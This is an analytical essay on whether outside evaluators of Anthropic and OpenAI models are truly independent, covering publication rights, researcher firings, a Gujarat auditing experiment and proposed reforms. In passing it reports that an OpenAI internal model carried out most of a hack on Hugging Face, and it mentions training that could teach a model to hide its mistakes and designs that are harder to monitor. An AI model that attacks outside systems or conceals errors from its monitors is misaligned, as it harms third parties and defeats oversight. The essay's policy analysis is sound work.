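In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly become more open.

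Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A company can still influence a report a great deal through redactions alone. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

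To stop secrets from reaching rivals, the companies discussed having their own employees watch the embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. METR's record gives them some grounds for caution, since METR reports in its updates that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an engineer would probably speak less freely with a colleague from management in the room, and separate teams for each company would be hard to staff because the field has so few specialists.

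The hardest cases are those in which a trade secret is also evidence of a danger. If a scoring rule used in training teaches a model to hide its mistakes, the rule may be a valuable trade secret, but auditors can't explain the danger in their report without describing the rule.

Anthropic's final terms for METR, which it announced on 15 October, do a fairly good job of limiting the company's control over what METR publishes. Anthropic can't veto what METR says about risks, incidents or company practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories that both sides agreed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object in public without revealing the missing material, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. An unjustified redaction would therefore embarrass Anthropic somewhat. The terms are also better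 than those for METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, when Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. Those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier don't, though their reports are subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Anthropic first announced that SecureBio was in the lowest tier, then deleted the statement from its blog post. Reuters also removed it, according to the correction to Soni's story, *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*, so SecureBio's current publication rights are unclear. SecureBio's policy against letting developers cut unfavourable results would be hard to reconcile with a developer's right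 to approve the whole report.

### What Apollo may repeat

Apollo Research plans two reports on its work inside OpenAI, covering its methods, conclusions, limitations and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

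Thezvi quotes stricter terms for conversations with employees. Apollo can publish information from such a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if the logs confirm it. If the logs no longer exist, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, and without it readers might learn only that the company refused to attest to something. The rule has a sensible purpose, since one engineer's memory may be wrong. But if the contract allowed it, Apollo could do what a newspaper would and report the claim as unconfirmed, along with the company's reply.

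Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that did most of the hacking of Hugging Face was one of these.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor also depends on employees who aren't afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was METR's main technical contact, and he and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

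Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets. He denied sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

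In an open letter, the three fired researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a news story about new OpenAI designs that are harder to monitor. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email but had told an executive. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

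OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. It said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns and never fires anyone for that. It also said it agreed with their recommendations on outside assessors and on keeping models easy to monitor. OpenAI gave no details of the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length.

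Outsiders can't tell whether the three left out something damaging, or whether OpenAI is using vague rules to punish people it found inconvenient. Either way, other employees have reason to be careful, because they don't know which conversations OpenAI would treat as a breach. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He has a stake in the dispute and was relaying what others told him, so his account is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is.

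OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by giving staff a written list of what they may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. The signatories of the September letter want protection from retaliation, and METR has proposed private interviews with staff. The dismissed researchers addressed their own letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee could read the confidential file and announce whether the dismissals followed a policy that existed at the time, without disclosing any secrets.

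### People who change sides

Many people in this field have worked both for AI developers and for the organizations that check them. When Korbak and Balesni wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with other researchers in 2025, Korbak worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. Both then joined OpenAI. Paul Christiano and Miles Brundage left OpenAI and went on to work on testing or auditing frontier AI. Christiano has since returned as a director of OpenAI's foundation.

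Evaluators need some staff from AI companies, because people who have trained a frontier model know where to look for problems, and few outside the companies have done it. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees may own shares they can't sell for some time. If a new evaluator still holds $2 million of stock in her old employer, a report that reduces the stock's value by 5 per cent costs her $100,000. Apollo's recusal rule addresses this conflict of interest.

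Hopes for a future job are harder to police because they leave no record. An evaluator in her twenties may expect to work next for one of the companies she is inspecting. She has no financial interest to declare, but she may not want to be known there as the person who delayed a launch.

### A test of auditors' incentives in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state required certain polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

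The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In the control group, 240 factories carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
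- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as within the limit when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

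The factories in the new system also polluted less. Their emissions averaged 0.21 standard deviations below the control group's, a modest improvement relative to how widely factories differ. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The researchers tested the changes as a package, so it is difficult to say how much each one contributed.

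### From chimneys to AI

Auditors who knew how to measure factory smoke still reported falsely when the factory chose and paid them. By the same reasoning, more training won't make AI evaluators' reports reliable if the evaluators depend on pleasing the developer.

Other parts of the Gujarat result apply less easily to AI audits. Smoke has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second team could show that a reading was false. Two competent AI evaluators might disagree about whether a model tried to deceive anyone. Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, whereas METR has described softer effects on tone, emphasis and what to leave out. Repeating a test can expose a false number, but it can't show that a report left something out.

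Factories reduced their pollution because the regulator could order them to close. A frontier developer in the United States faces no comparable, settled penalty for a bad audit, so honest reports alone might change its behaviour less. Random assignment also works best with many similar factories and many interchangeable auditors, but SecureBio can't take over METR's work on runaway agents, and METR can't easily judge a virology test.

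Makers of shop agents and household robots will probably resemble Gujarat's factories more than OpenAI does. There may eventually be thousands of these makers, with products simple enough for many audit firms to test against the same criteria. A city that required an audit before robots could use its pavements could assign auditors at random from the start.

### Pooled fees, rechecks and licences

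Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to pay for assessments of frontier AI. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Even the lowest contribution equals the yearly budget of the US government's testing centre. The companies could still exert pressure by threatening to stop paying, so the fund would work better if the law made contributions compulsory.

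Random assignment could begin on a small scale. Where several qualified teams exist, the fund could exclude those with a conflict of interest and pick one of the rest at random. Where only one team has the skill, the fund could still choose at random which of its tests another team will repeat. If an auditor falsified 5 results out of 50 and a second team repeated 10 at random, there would be about a 69 per cent chance that at least one false result was among them. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available, which would cost little.

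Rotation would limit how long an assessor stays with one company, as the United Kingdom requires for the auditors of listed companies. But embedded evaluators may need months to understand a company's systems, so rotation could force them to leave just as they became useful. Replacing only some of the team each year would help. A cooling-off period, during which evaluators couldn't take a job at a company they had examined, would deal more directly with their hopes of being hired there. It would also make evaluators harder to recruit, unless someone paid them during the wait.

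These rules need enforcement, so many reformers also want someone to supervise the auditors. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes that governments license "independent verification organisations". Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without such oversight, evaluators who depend on the big developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft the part of the federal FRONTIER Act that would create these organisations. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws, one setting up a framework for these organisations and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both.

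Licensing discourages auditors from being too lenient, provided the supervisor checks their work and is willing to revoke their licences. Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator skipped these checks and received false reports for years. A public registry helps people find an auditor but gives little evidence of whether that auditor reports truthfully.

Pooled fees and rechecks seem the most promising remedies for frontier companies, because they don't require many interchangeable evaluators. Auditors should also have the publication rights that METR has at Anthropic, since their findings can be cut even when their funding is secure.

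### How independent each arrangement is

The ratings below are judgements of how independent each checker is of the developer. "Strong" means the developer has little influence or the checker can see most of what it needs.

| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | What the checker can see | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own trial, as at Andon Labs | Weak: the developer | Weak: the developer | Strong: everything | Weak: the developer chooses what to disclose |
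| Advisory board, as at Axon until 2022 | Weak: the company | Weak: usually the company | Partial: early plans, but not always in time | Partial: the board, usually with the company's permission |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Weak: directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board | Weak: OpenAI's own foundation | Partial: broad rights, but few staff to use them | Weak: its proceedings are confidential |
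| TÜV SÜD's audits of Aurora and Waymo | Weak: the company | Weak: the company | Partial: procedures and staff, not proof that the vehicles are safe | Weak: the company announces the result |
| AIUC-1 certification | Weak: the applicant picks the auditor | Weak: the applicant | Strong for one product: code, settings and logs | Weak: buyers may see only the certificate |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Weak: Anthropic | Weak: Anthropic | Unclear: terms still developing in October | Weak: Anthropic can approve new evaluators' reports |
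| METR at Anthropic | Weak: Anthropic | Strong: donors, apart from free use of models | Strong: nearly the same as internal risk assessors | Strong: METR, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Weak: OpenAI | Partial: normally a fee that doesn't depend on findings | Partial: training records, but only selected staff | Partial: Apollo, with limits on evidence and interviews |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong: the government | Strong: taxpayers | Partial: what developers agree to share | Strong: the institute reports its own findings |
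| US government testing centre | Strong: the government | Strong: taxpayers | Partial: what developers agree to share | Weak: it has stopped publishing its safety reports |
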